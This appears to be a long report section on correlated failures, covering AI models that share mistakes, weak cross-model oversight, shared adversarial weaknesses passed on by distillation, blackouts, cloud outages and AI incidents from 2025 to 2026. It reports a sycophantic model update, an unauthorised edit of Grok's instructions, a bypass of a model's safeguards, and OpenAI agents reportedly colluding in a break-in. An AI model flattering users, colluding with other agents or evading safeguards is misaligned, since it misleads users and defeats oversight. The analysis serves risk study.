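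*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement among the 15 models it compares. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, partly because of shared mistakes and partly because the vote counted weak and strong models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would do just as well, so this figure isn't evidence that the group as a whole knew nearly everything.

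### When one model checks another

People cannot review everything that AI systems produce, so developers often use one model to check another. This is useful only if the checker catches the first model's mistakes. Suppose both models get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker will approve a wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions, because it would have to choose the same wrong option by chance. If the checker instead gets half of the first model's missed questions wrong, and chooses the same wrong option on 60% of those, it will approve wrong answers on 3% of all questions, nine times as many.

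Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

(A − E)/(1 − E),

where A is how often the models agree and E is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree on about 81% of four-option questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. For two models that are 50% accurate, E is only 33%, so the same 90% agreement gives a similarity of 0.85. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it can detect that two models gave different answers but were both close to undecided.

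By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

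Kim and colleagues found that AI models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges underrated more accurate models because they could not recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong. If a developer uses an older model to check a newer one, the older model may therefore approve mistakes that both models make and reject some correct answers.

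Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when they were less similar to the weaker ones. Because leading models are similar to one another, AI overseers from different companies may share the kind of blind spot that weakens a panel of judges.

### Weaknesses shared by a pool of models

Ordinary test questions reveal shared weaknesses only by chance, but an attacker looks for them deliberately. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how exposed a whole pool of models is by estimating the smallest number of different malicious inputs that would together defeat a chosen share of the pool, then dividing it by the number of models. For eight models, the score is 1 if each needs a different input and one eighth if a single input defeats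 them all.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues were especially interested in distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it because it is a cheap way to pass on abilities, but it might also pass on weaknesses. The researchers tested pools of models before and after training them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and again after further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model in the pool.

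| Pool | Before | After DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6's outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

A regulator who tests each model separately can miss much of this change. In a third pool, made up of ten small models, the score for defeating 85% of the pool fell by 15% during training, while the models' average individual resistance fell by only about 5%.

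Variety did help in a simpler experiment with programs that recognise handwritten digits. Pools of programs with different designs and training methods took more inputs to defeat than pools of programs that differed only in their random starting points. Training all the programs in a pool on the answers of a single teacher model removed some of this advantage.

These numbers are estimates, because a better search might find inputs that defeat more models at once. The tests also assumed an attacker with full access to the models' internals, which outsiders normally lack for the leading commercial models. Additional training can weaken a model's safeguards regardless of the training data, so shared weaknesses may explain only part of the decline. Even so, a customer who buys from two vendors would want to know whether one vendor trained its model on the other's outputs.

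### A simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines whether similar models can destabilise a market. The researchers first gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market and recorded how much each would buy or sell. Some agreement is healthy, because every sensible trader buys an asset that is worth $120 and costs $100. The researchers therefore removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, and measured the correlation in what remained.

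More capable models made more strongly correlated trades, while coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Ross and colleagues also estimated that averaging the models' decisions could remove only about half of the variance of a single model's trades, however many models were included. The variance formula predicts the same kind of floor.

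The evidence about companies is limited. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and at most four of those could have shared a company, which is too few to rule out a difference between same-company pairs and other pairs. Kim and colleagues found such a difference using hundreds of models. It is also unclear which models count as capable. GPT-5.4 nano was near the bottom of Ross and colleagues' list on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but near the top in a ranking based on users' preferences.

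Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with a single asset whose true value they controlled. When the AI traders had accurate information, their similar behaviour was an advantage. They kept the price closer to the true value than traders who bought and sold at random did, and the price became more accurate as their share of the market grew.

In another version, every AI trader received eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error then grew with the share of AI traders. When they made up the whole market, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of random traders.

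That figure applies only to an extreme case, in which the misleading comments were unanimous and told the models to trade on a lower value. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. The random traders were a weak comparison because they ignored all information and so could not be misled, whereas human traders might have believed the comments too. Most importantly, each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the experiment shows the danger of everyone using similar models with the same bad information, but not whether using models from several vendors would have reduced it.

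### Whether AI errors spread to people

Human judgement can serve as a backup as long as people do not adopt the models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that people had done so. He asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so he described them as a single oracle with some noise.

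The correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence that the models make similar forecasts, because all three models' errors include the same outcome. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two people picked random numbers between 0 and 1 as forecasts for events that happen half the time, their forecasts would be unrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

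Spiro's main counter-evidence comes from human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. These forecasts moved towards the AI forecasts, but he could explain this by people learning more about the true outcome. After accounting for that, he found no statistically significant influence from AI. The human forecasts were also much more accurate than the best model's.

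This evidence is encouraging but limited. Spiro's study had only a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true effect was as large as he estimated. Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters, so they may be less likely than most people to copy a machine. The study also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few people had used such AI systems for long. People who have relied on AI for years might behave differently. The AI forecasts also came from models that did not exist at the time.

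Another of Spiro's results suggests that people can also influence models. Before ChatGPT, people and models tended to be overconfident about the same subjects, possibly because the models had learned from human writing. That comparison covered only five subjects, and the resemblance disappeared in the later data. If the resemblance is real, a person could make the same mistake as a model without consulting it.

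### Buying from several vendors

A second vendor protects a customer from problems that affect only the first, such as an outage. These experiments did not test outages, so they give no reason to doubt that benefit. A second model also catches some wrong answers, but it probably gives much less protection than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

Customers can choose a better backup by testing models on past cases where they know the correct answer. Suppose a customer's main model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A second model also makes 100, 60 of them on the same cases as the main model. A third makes 130, but only 20 on the same cases as the main model. The third model is the better backup despite being less accurate overall, because it is right in 80 of the 100 cases the main model gets wrong, while the second is right in only 40.

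It also matters what happens when two models disagree. Knight and Leveson described an Airbus A310 control system that ran two programs and disconnected itself if their results differed too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. A hospital could similarly send disagreements between two models to a doctor, but this would not catch cases where both models confidently give the same wrong answer. To catch those errors, the hospital needs another check, such as a laboratory test or a diagnosis that a doctor makes before seeing the models' answers.

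### What tests cannot show about catastrophes

The most dangerous failures may be too rare for any of these tests to find. Even if two models never failed together on any of Helm's 14,042 questions, the true rate of joint failure could plausibly be as high as one question in 4,700. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar cases a day would have more than 200 joint failures daily. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about software on which lives depend. They concluded that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the programs must be extremely reliable.

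Benchmarks also give a trivial mistake the same weight as one that could kill a patient. Their questions tend to cover familiar situations, so a low correlation between models' errors on them doesn't guarantee that the models will fail independently in unusual cases, where Cohen and colleagues' analysis implies they are most likely to fail together.

Most of these studies test each model by itself, but agents can influence one another, and some of OpenAI's agents acted together in July 2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may reinforce each other's errors and produce a false consensus. They recommend combining simulations with data from real use, and increasing a system's exposure to possible harm in stages.

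A simulated market can include such interactions, but only those its designers thought of. Ross and colleagues' market had one asset and no authority that could halt trading, and its losses could not spread to banks or employers. This simulation can show how a group of similar traders might push a price in the wrong direction, but not how likely a real crash is or how much it would cost.

Measuring shared mistakes will also become harder as models improve. A model that answers nearly every benchmark question correctly leaves few mistakes to compare with those of other models, so researchers will need harder questions.

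## The record of failures in power grids, cloud services and shared software

Benchmarks cannot measure how often AI models fail together in the rarest cases, just as tests cannot measure how often a whole power grid collapses. But engineers have decades of real blackouts to count, and investigators have reconstructed some recent failures almost second by second.

### How much rarer large blackouts are than small ones

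*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) brings together blackout data from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In each case, the probability of a blackout fell with its size roughly according to a power law, so every tenfold increase in size reduced the probability by about the same factor. If failures within a grid were independent, the probability would fall exponentially, and very large blackouts would practically never happen.

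Suppose a grid has ten blackouts a year of more than 300 megawatts (MW) and one a year of more than 3,000 MW. A power law fitted to those figures implies a blackout of more than 30,000 MW every ten years, while an exponential curve implies one every ten billion years. North America lost about 30,000 MW in August 1996 and 62,000 MW in August 2003, when 50 million people in eight US states and two Canadian provinces had no electricity.

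*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) estimates the distribution of blackout sizes from 512 blackouts between 1984 and 2006, recorded by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards. The paper ranks the blackouts by size and plots rank against size on logarithmic axes. If the probability of a blackout larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −α.

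Smaller blackouts do not follow the line, so the estimate of α depends on where the tail starts. Carreras and colleagues tried many starting points, chose the one with the closest fit and calculated α from the blackouts above it. For the western grid, the tail started at 260 MW and α was 0.98, give or take 0.10.

When α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare. If damage is also proportional to size, blackouts of 3,000 to 30,000 MW do as much total damage in the long run as those of 300 to 3,000 MW. Carreras and colleagues found that blackouts above 1,000 MW posed a greater risk in the western grid than medium-sized ones. They also advise against using the average size of past blackouts, because a single large event can change it a lot.

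Small differences in α change how much of the total damage comes from large blackouts. Each tenfold range of sizes does 10^(1−α) times as much damage as the range below it. This factor is about 0.7 using the α estimate for all of North America (1.16) and about 1.5 using the estimate for the eastern grid (0.82). The eastern estimate is less reliable because a power law fits that grid's data poorly. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) maintains that modern methods clearly point to a finite average size, which requires an α above 1. The record therefore shows that large blackouts cause a substantial part of the damage, but not that they always cause most of it.

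The power law must also have an upper limit, since no blackout can be larger than the connected grid. None of North America's main grids has ever failed completely, so Carreras and colleagues cannot tell whether such an event is rare or almost impossible.

Researchers disagree about why blackouts follow this pattern. Dobson and colleagues think economic pressure keeps grids close to a critical point. As long as blackouts are rare, companies send more power through the same lines, and after a large blackout they upgrade the system. Dobson and colleagues warn that some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually cause more large ones. AI could have a similar problem if a provider became so reliable that its customers stopped maintaining backups.

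*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* offers another explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When a failing grid breaks into islands, the largest city in an island mostly determines how much demand goes unserved. If this is right, a very uneven distribution of users is enough to produce very large failures, which would be a concern for AI because a few providers serve most users.

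In some simulations, blackouts are either very small or very large, with few in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues found in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) that a model can produce either this pattern or a power law, depending on how much overload its lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. In a grid with the first pattern, years of small blackouts would give little warning of a very large one.

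Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found in *Large blackouts in North America* that large blackouts had not become less frequent in the United States between 1984 and 2006.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel that included regulators and was led by experts from two unaffected operators. The panel found no single cause. Voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

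The conditions had developed during the morning, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Operators had damped oscillations on the grid, but their measures reduced the power on some transmission lines, which raises voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators would disconnect. Staff had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.

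At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the loss in Granada.

The automatic defences started. They disconnect customers when there is too little generation, which is the usual danger. But disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, so it could not correct excessive voltage.

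This was a cascade, but shared weaknesses helped it spread. Many renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional ones were not controlling voltage as required. Many generators' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid, so devices meant to protect individual power plants helped to bring down the whole system.

Standard safety checks had not revealed the danger. Digital Substation reports that the grid was "N-1 secure" that morning, meaning it could survive the loss of any one component, but that test does not cover many components disconnecting for the same reason. The voltage rise was also too brief to count as a violation on Europe's official incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds above 110% of the normal level. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that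 reproduces part of the report, gives the time above that level as 16 seconds.

The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Power Peak Digest reports that the transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day in Portugal and at 04:00 in Spain, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. At least eight people may have died from related causes such as candle fires and generator fumes, according to the encyclopaedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*.

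Estimates of Spain's losses from the blackout differ by a factor of four. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the main business lobby put them at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output. The government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025), and CaixaBank's estimate was nearly €400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025). CaixaBank worked from card payments and cash withdrawals and, according to CaixaBank Research, assumed no effect on investment or trade. That assumption probably makes its figure too low, because some industrial ovens were damaged and oil refineries expected to need a week or more to resume full operation.

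A small area of southern France also lost power very briefly, but people in the rest of Europe noticed no disturbance. Seconds earlier, the failing grid was still connected to one several times the size of Spain's, but the lines between them disconnected, which kept the collapse from spreading.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that large organisations run on their Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it distributed an update meant to recognise new attack techniques. According to SecurityWeek, the program that checked the update expected different inputs from the program that used it. Affected computers tried to read memory they should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had not run the test that would have caught the mismatch.

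The CrowdStrike update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft pointed out that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but hospitals and airlines were among those hit, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. A product's share of all computers is therefore a poor measure of how much depends on it.

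This was a common-cause failure. The same file crashed every computer, and no computer caused another to crash. A spare computer would not have helped a hospital if the spare ran the same software and received the same update.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but many others were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July the number of Windows computers connected to its service was more than 97% of the number before the update. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update, which is within the normal weekly variation. These figures do not show when hospitals and airlines were working normally again.

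Delta Air Lines alone claimed losses of $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*. Delta was seeking damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so it had an incentive to estimate its losses on the high side.

Trying the update on a few thousand computers first would have exposed the fault within minutes, because the update crashed computers immediately. Gradual release is a weaker safeguard for an AI model that runs normally but gives bad advice in unusual cases, since those cases might not arise during the trial.

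### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Many of its services depend on one of its databases, DynamoDB, which software finds by looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. One AWS program writes plans for DynamoDB's DNS entries, and three copies of a second program apply those plans. The copies run in separate locations so that they can back one another up.

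AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes how the copies of the automatic system interfered with one another late on 19 October 2025. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new plan with a much older one. Another was clearing away old plans at that moment and deleted the plan the first had just applied. This left the database's directory entry empty, so software could no longer find the database, and the automatic system could not repair the entry. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* records an earlier failure of the same database service in the same region in September 2015.

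The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the entry in a little over two and a half hours, and customers could reconnect to the database by 2:40 a.m. But the wider outage lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 80% of it came after the original fault had been fixed.

The recovery process caused the delay. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its record of which ones it could use. It then tried to re-register so many at once that attempts expired before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers restricted new requests and restarted parts of the system. A backlog of network settings followed. Automatic health checks then wrongly classified working equipment as broken and removed it from service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

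The outage therefore began as a common-cause failure, in which everything that needed the database lost access to it at the same time, and then became a cascade. It crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. It also affected some customers who used AWS elsewhere, because signing in and certain database queries relied on a service in Virginia. AWS did not estimate what its customers lost.

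InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage set off a debate about keeping copies in several regions. Redundancy helped where it did not depend on the failed region. Customers who already had copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Servers that were already running stayed healthy.

AWS's customer support site switched successfully to its backup in another region, but a component that supplied account information returned invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to ignore this component if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were invalid. A hospital that switches to a second AI model only when the first stops responding would likewise have no protection when the first gives wrong answers.

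### Data centres as a danger to the grid

The data centres that run AI now use so much electricity that they can disturb the grid. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia led 60 data centres to switch to backup power at the same moment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, which did not return for hours, partly because many sites had to reconnect by hand.

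NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that grid planners had long prepared for losing large power stations, but not for losing so many customers at once. When demand disappears, both frequency and voltage rise. Operators had to bring the voltage back down, although it never reached a dangerous level. NERC's *Incident Review* warns that such a loss of demand can happen even when the grid's own equipment clears a fault normally.

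A data centre protects its customers by disconnecting from the grid at the first sign of trouble. When dozens disconnect at once, they threaten the supply they all need. Banks face the same conflict between individual and collective safety when they all diversify into the same investments.

These events are getting larger. In a second event, on 17 February 2025, demand fell by about 1,500 MW according to the grid operator PJM, or 1,800 MW according to NERC's chief engineer (Energy Connects, *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*). On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid after another line fault. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls this the largest such transfer PJM has experienced.

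PJM describes two waves of disconnections in July 2026. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first, and the resulting rise in voltage led others using 1,099 MW to disconnect. This resembled the feedback in Spain, except that high voltage disconnected customers instead of generators. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. The data centres may have been doing many kinds of work besides AI, so these figures show how large the combined load has become, but not how much of it is due to AI.

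Data centres do not yet have to meet NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable ones and to submit the first by the end of the year. But those will not require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, and PJM expects that requirement only in 2027. Wind and solar plants in PJM used to disconnect too readily in the same way, and PJM's experience with them suggests that different settings can fix much of the problem.

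### Drone strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS warned that recovery would be prolonged because the damage was physical (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

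*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the strikes disrupted services including banking and payments. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* (2026) adds that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

AWS divides each region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one does not affect the others. The strikes put two of the three zones in the Emirates region out of service on the same day. Separating sites by a few miles protects much better against accidents than against an enemy who can choose several targets. Copies in a distant country would have been safer, if the law allowed the customer to keep data there.

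### How AI compares with grids, clouds and banks

| | Power grid | Cloud service | Banking | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Reserves for losing a large power station | Other regions, if customers keep copies there | Banks' own capital, then central-bank loans | Older versions and rival models, but perhaps too little room for a leading provider's customers |
| Ability to isolate a fault | High: lines disconnect automatically | Good between regions, unless they share functions such as sign-in | Partial: closing a bank can still hurt its creditors | High for a model on the developer's servers, very low for downloaded copies |
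| Manual fallback | Local generators and batteries, for a limited time | Offline work, where staff have the data they need | Cash, mainly for small payments | Human staff, if they have kept their skills |
| Speed of spread | Seconds | Seconds to hours | Seconds in automated trading, hours or days in a bank run | Potentially seconds between agents; immediate for a shared flaw |
| Time to restore | 12 to 16 hours in Iberia | About 14.5 hours at AWS in 2025, longer after physical damage | Days for one failed bank, years after a major crisis | Possibly minutes with a sound older version, otherwise unknown |
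| Regulator with a view of the whole | Strong, though blind to many small generators | Partial, mainly through rules for critical suppliers | Strong, though supervisors did not prevent the 2008 crisis | Weak: no regulator has a live view of who depends on which model |
| Can the failing component act on its own? | Only by fixed rules | Mostly by fixed rules | Staff and trading programs can | Yes, if it is an agent |

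AI is safer than physical equipment in some respects because it is software. A developer that has kept an older version can return every customer to it. This does not help if the older version has the same flaw, and it does not undo actions that an agent has already taken. After CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, customers still had to repair the computers it had crashed.

An organisation that has prepared for an AI outage can also send its requests to another company's model, whereas nobody can change grids during a blackout. AI services can also queue less urgent requests, as AWS did during its recovery. A grid cannot make customers wait in the same way because it has to balance supply and demand continuously.

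AI failures can be harder to detect than power grid failures. Grid operators continuously measure voltage and frequency, and people notice a blackout immediately. No instrument measures whether a model's medical or legal advice has become less sound across millions of conversations.

Isolation plans borrowed from power grids assume that the failing part stays where it is, as a broken transformer does. An AI agent with access to other computers might copy files or start new processes there, so cutting off its original server may not stop it.

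Cloud and software failures also receive less outside scrutiny than grid failures. European law required an expert panel to investigate the Iberian blackout, and operators in Spain and Portugal supplied data. CrowdStrike and AWS published detailed accounts of their failures, but each was explaining its own mistakes. Grid engineers can therefore learn from their competitors' failures more easily than AI developers can.

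### Why none of these failures reached planetary scale

The $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe is roughly 5,500 times the business lobby's estimate for Spain, about $1.8 billion. If the whole world lost power for a day and, like Spain, lost 0.1% of a year's output, the cost would be about $120 billion. At that rate, it would take more than 80 days to reach the threshold. It would actually take fewer, because the damage would grow faster as water, fuel and medicine ran out, but the cost of one day would still be far below the threshold.

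These failures stayed small for several reasons, only some of which apply to AI. The first is that repairs took only hours or days. Portugal restarted its grid from power stations that can start without outside electricity. AWS had to repair some of its engineers' tools, which depended on the failed database, before recovery could continue. An AI developer could lose time in the same way if its engineers relied on the broken model to write and check software, unless they kept another model or could work without one.

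People could also postpone much of what they had planned. Spanish households spent 34% less than usual on the day of the blackout but made up some of the difference in the following days. Users of an AI model could do the same only if their work can wait.

Nearly all the failures were also accidents, and most of the faulty systems stopped working. None kept running for months while making harmful decisions, and nobody timed the failures to coincide with another crisis. The drone strikes were deliberate but damaged only three buildings in two countries, whereas a weakness in a shared model would expose every copy.

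The blackout in Iberia stopped at the edge of the Iberian grid, the CrowdStrike crash affected only computers that ran its software, and most of AWS's trouble was in one region. The leading AI models already have users on every continent, whereas no power grid covers the world.

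## Incidents at AI developers, 2025 to 2026

AI developers have now had a few incidents that offer more direct evidence than blackouts and cloud outages of how a failure of concentrated AI might unfold. In April 2025 OpenAI sent a faulty update to everyone who used its most popular model. Three weeks later someone at xAI rewrote the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, without permission. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. A month later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to work separately worked together to break into another company's systems.

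### A faulty update for everyone

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 by OpenAI's count. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI replaced it with a version that flattered people. It praised poor ideas, confirmed users' doubts, and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained the cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the new version despite the testers' doubts.

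Unlike CrowdStrike in 2024, OpenAI first tested its update on a small group. The result was misleading because the trial measured users' approval, and people tend to like a model that agrees with them, even when it agrees too much.

Soon after the update reached all users, people posted examples of the model's absurd praise. Users could complain or leave, but only OpenAI could replace the model. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April as a stopgap, started restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about a day later. The episode lasted roughly five days.

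The incident was short because OpenAI still had the older version of the model and the fault was obvious to anyone who read a few conversations. A model that gave slightly worse advice about medicines, in a neutral tone, might have stayed in use for months.

Nobody knows how much harm the update did. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and risky decisions. If one in 10,000 weekly users had acted on bad advice, 50,000 people would have done so, and restoring the old model could not have undone their actions. OpenAI later promised to block a launch when testers have serious doubts about a model's behaviour, even if the measurements look good.

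### A change by one insider

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Elon Musk controls both companies. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball or television. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic.

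These instructions are a short text that a developer adds to every conversation. One person can edit the text in a few minutes and the change affects every user straight away, whereas retraining a model takes a team and a lot of computing.

Users of X were the first to notice the edit to Grok, because the replies it caused were public and unrelated to the questions. Fewer people would have noticed if the edit had altered only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa. The replies stopped within about a day, and xAI did not say how many people had seen them.

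xAI already had a review process for such changes, and by its own account the person responsible had got round it. It promised further checks so that no employee could change the instructions without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night, and began publishing the instructions. Publication lets outsiders look for a biased instruction themselves, though they have to trust that the published text is the one Grok actually uses.

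A similar problem had occurred at xAI in February 2025, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. Despite the new checks, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X in July 2025 after another change, which xAI said had been live for 16 hours.

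A second reviewer protects well against a careless or rogue employee but poorly against the owner, who can overrule or dismiss the reviewer. xAI did not name the person behind the edit in May, and Musk had publicly made similar claims about South Africa himself, so outsiders could not check whether the change was unauthorised, as the company said.

### Withdrawal by order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners to find and fix weaknesses in software. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government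 directive to suspend access* (2026).

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US Commerce Department order, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the order, and calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

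The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if governments withdrew models for findings like this, developers could release almost nothing new. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in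 law.

Anthropic did this testing itself and had a strong interest in a reassuring result. The government's caution can also be defended. By Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Officials who hear that someone has bypassed those safeguards may reasonably act before they know how serious the bypass is. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it for defence.

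Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, more than six times as long as it had been on sale. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations, but other partners, including those abroad, had to wait longer. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before.

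Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Three days after deployment, that could only be the number who had access, not the number who depended on it. All other Claude models stayed available, so most users could go back to Opus 4.8 or another model they had used the week before. Customers with an account at a rival could use that instead.

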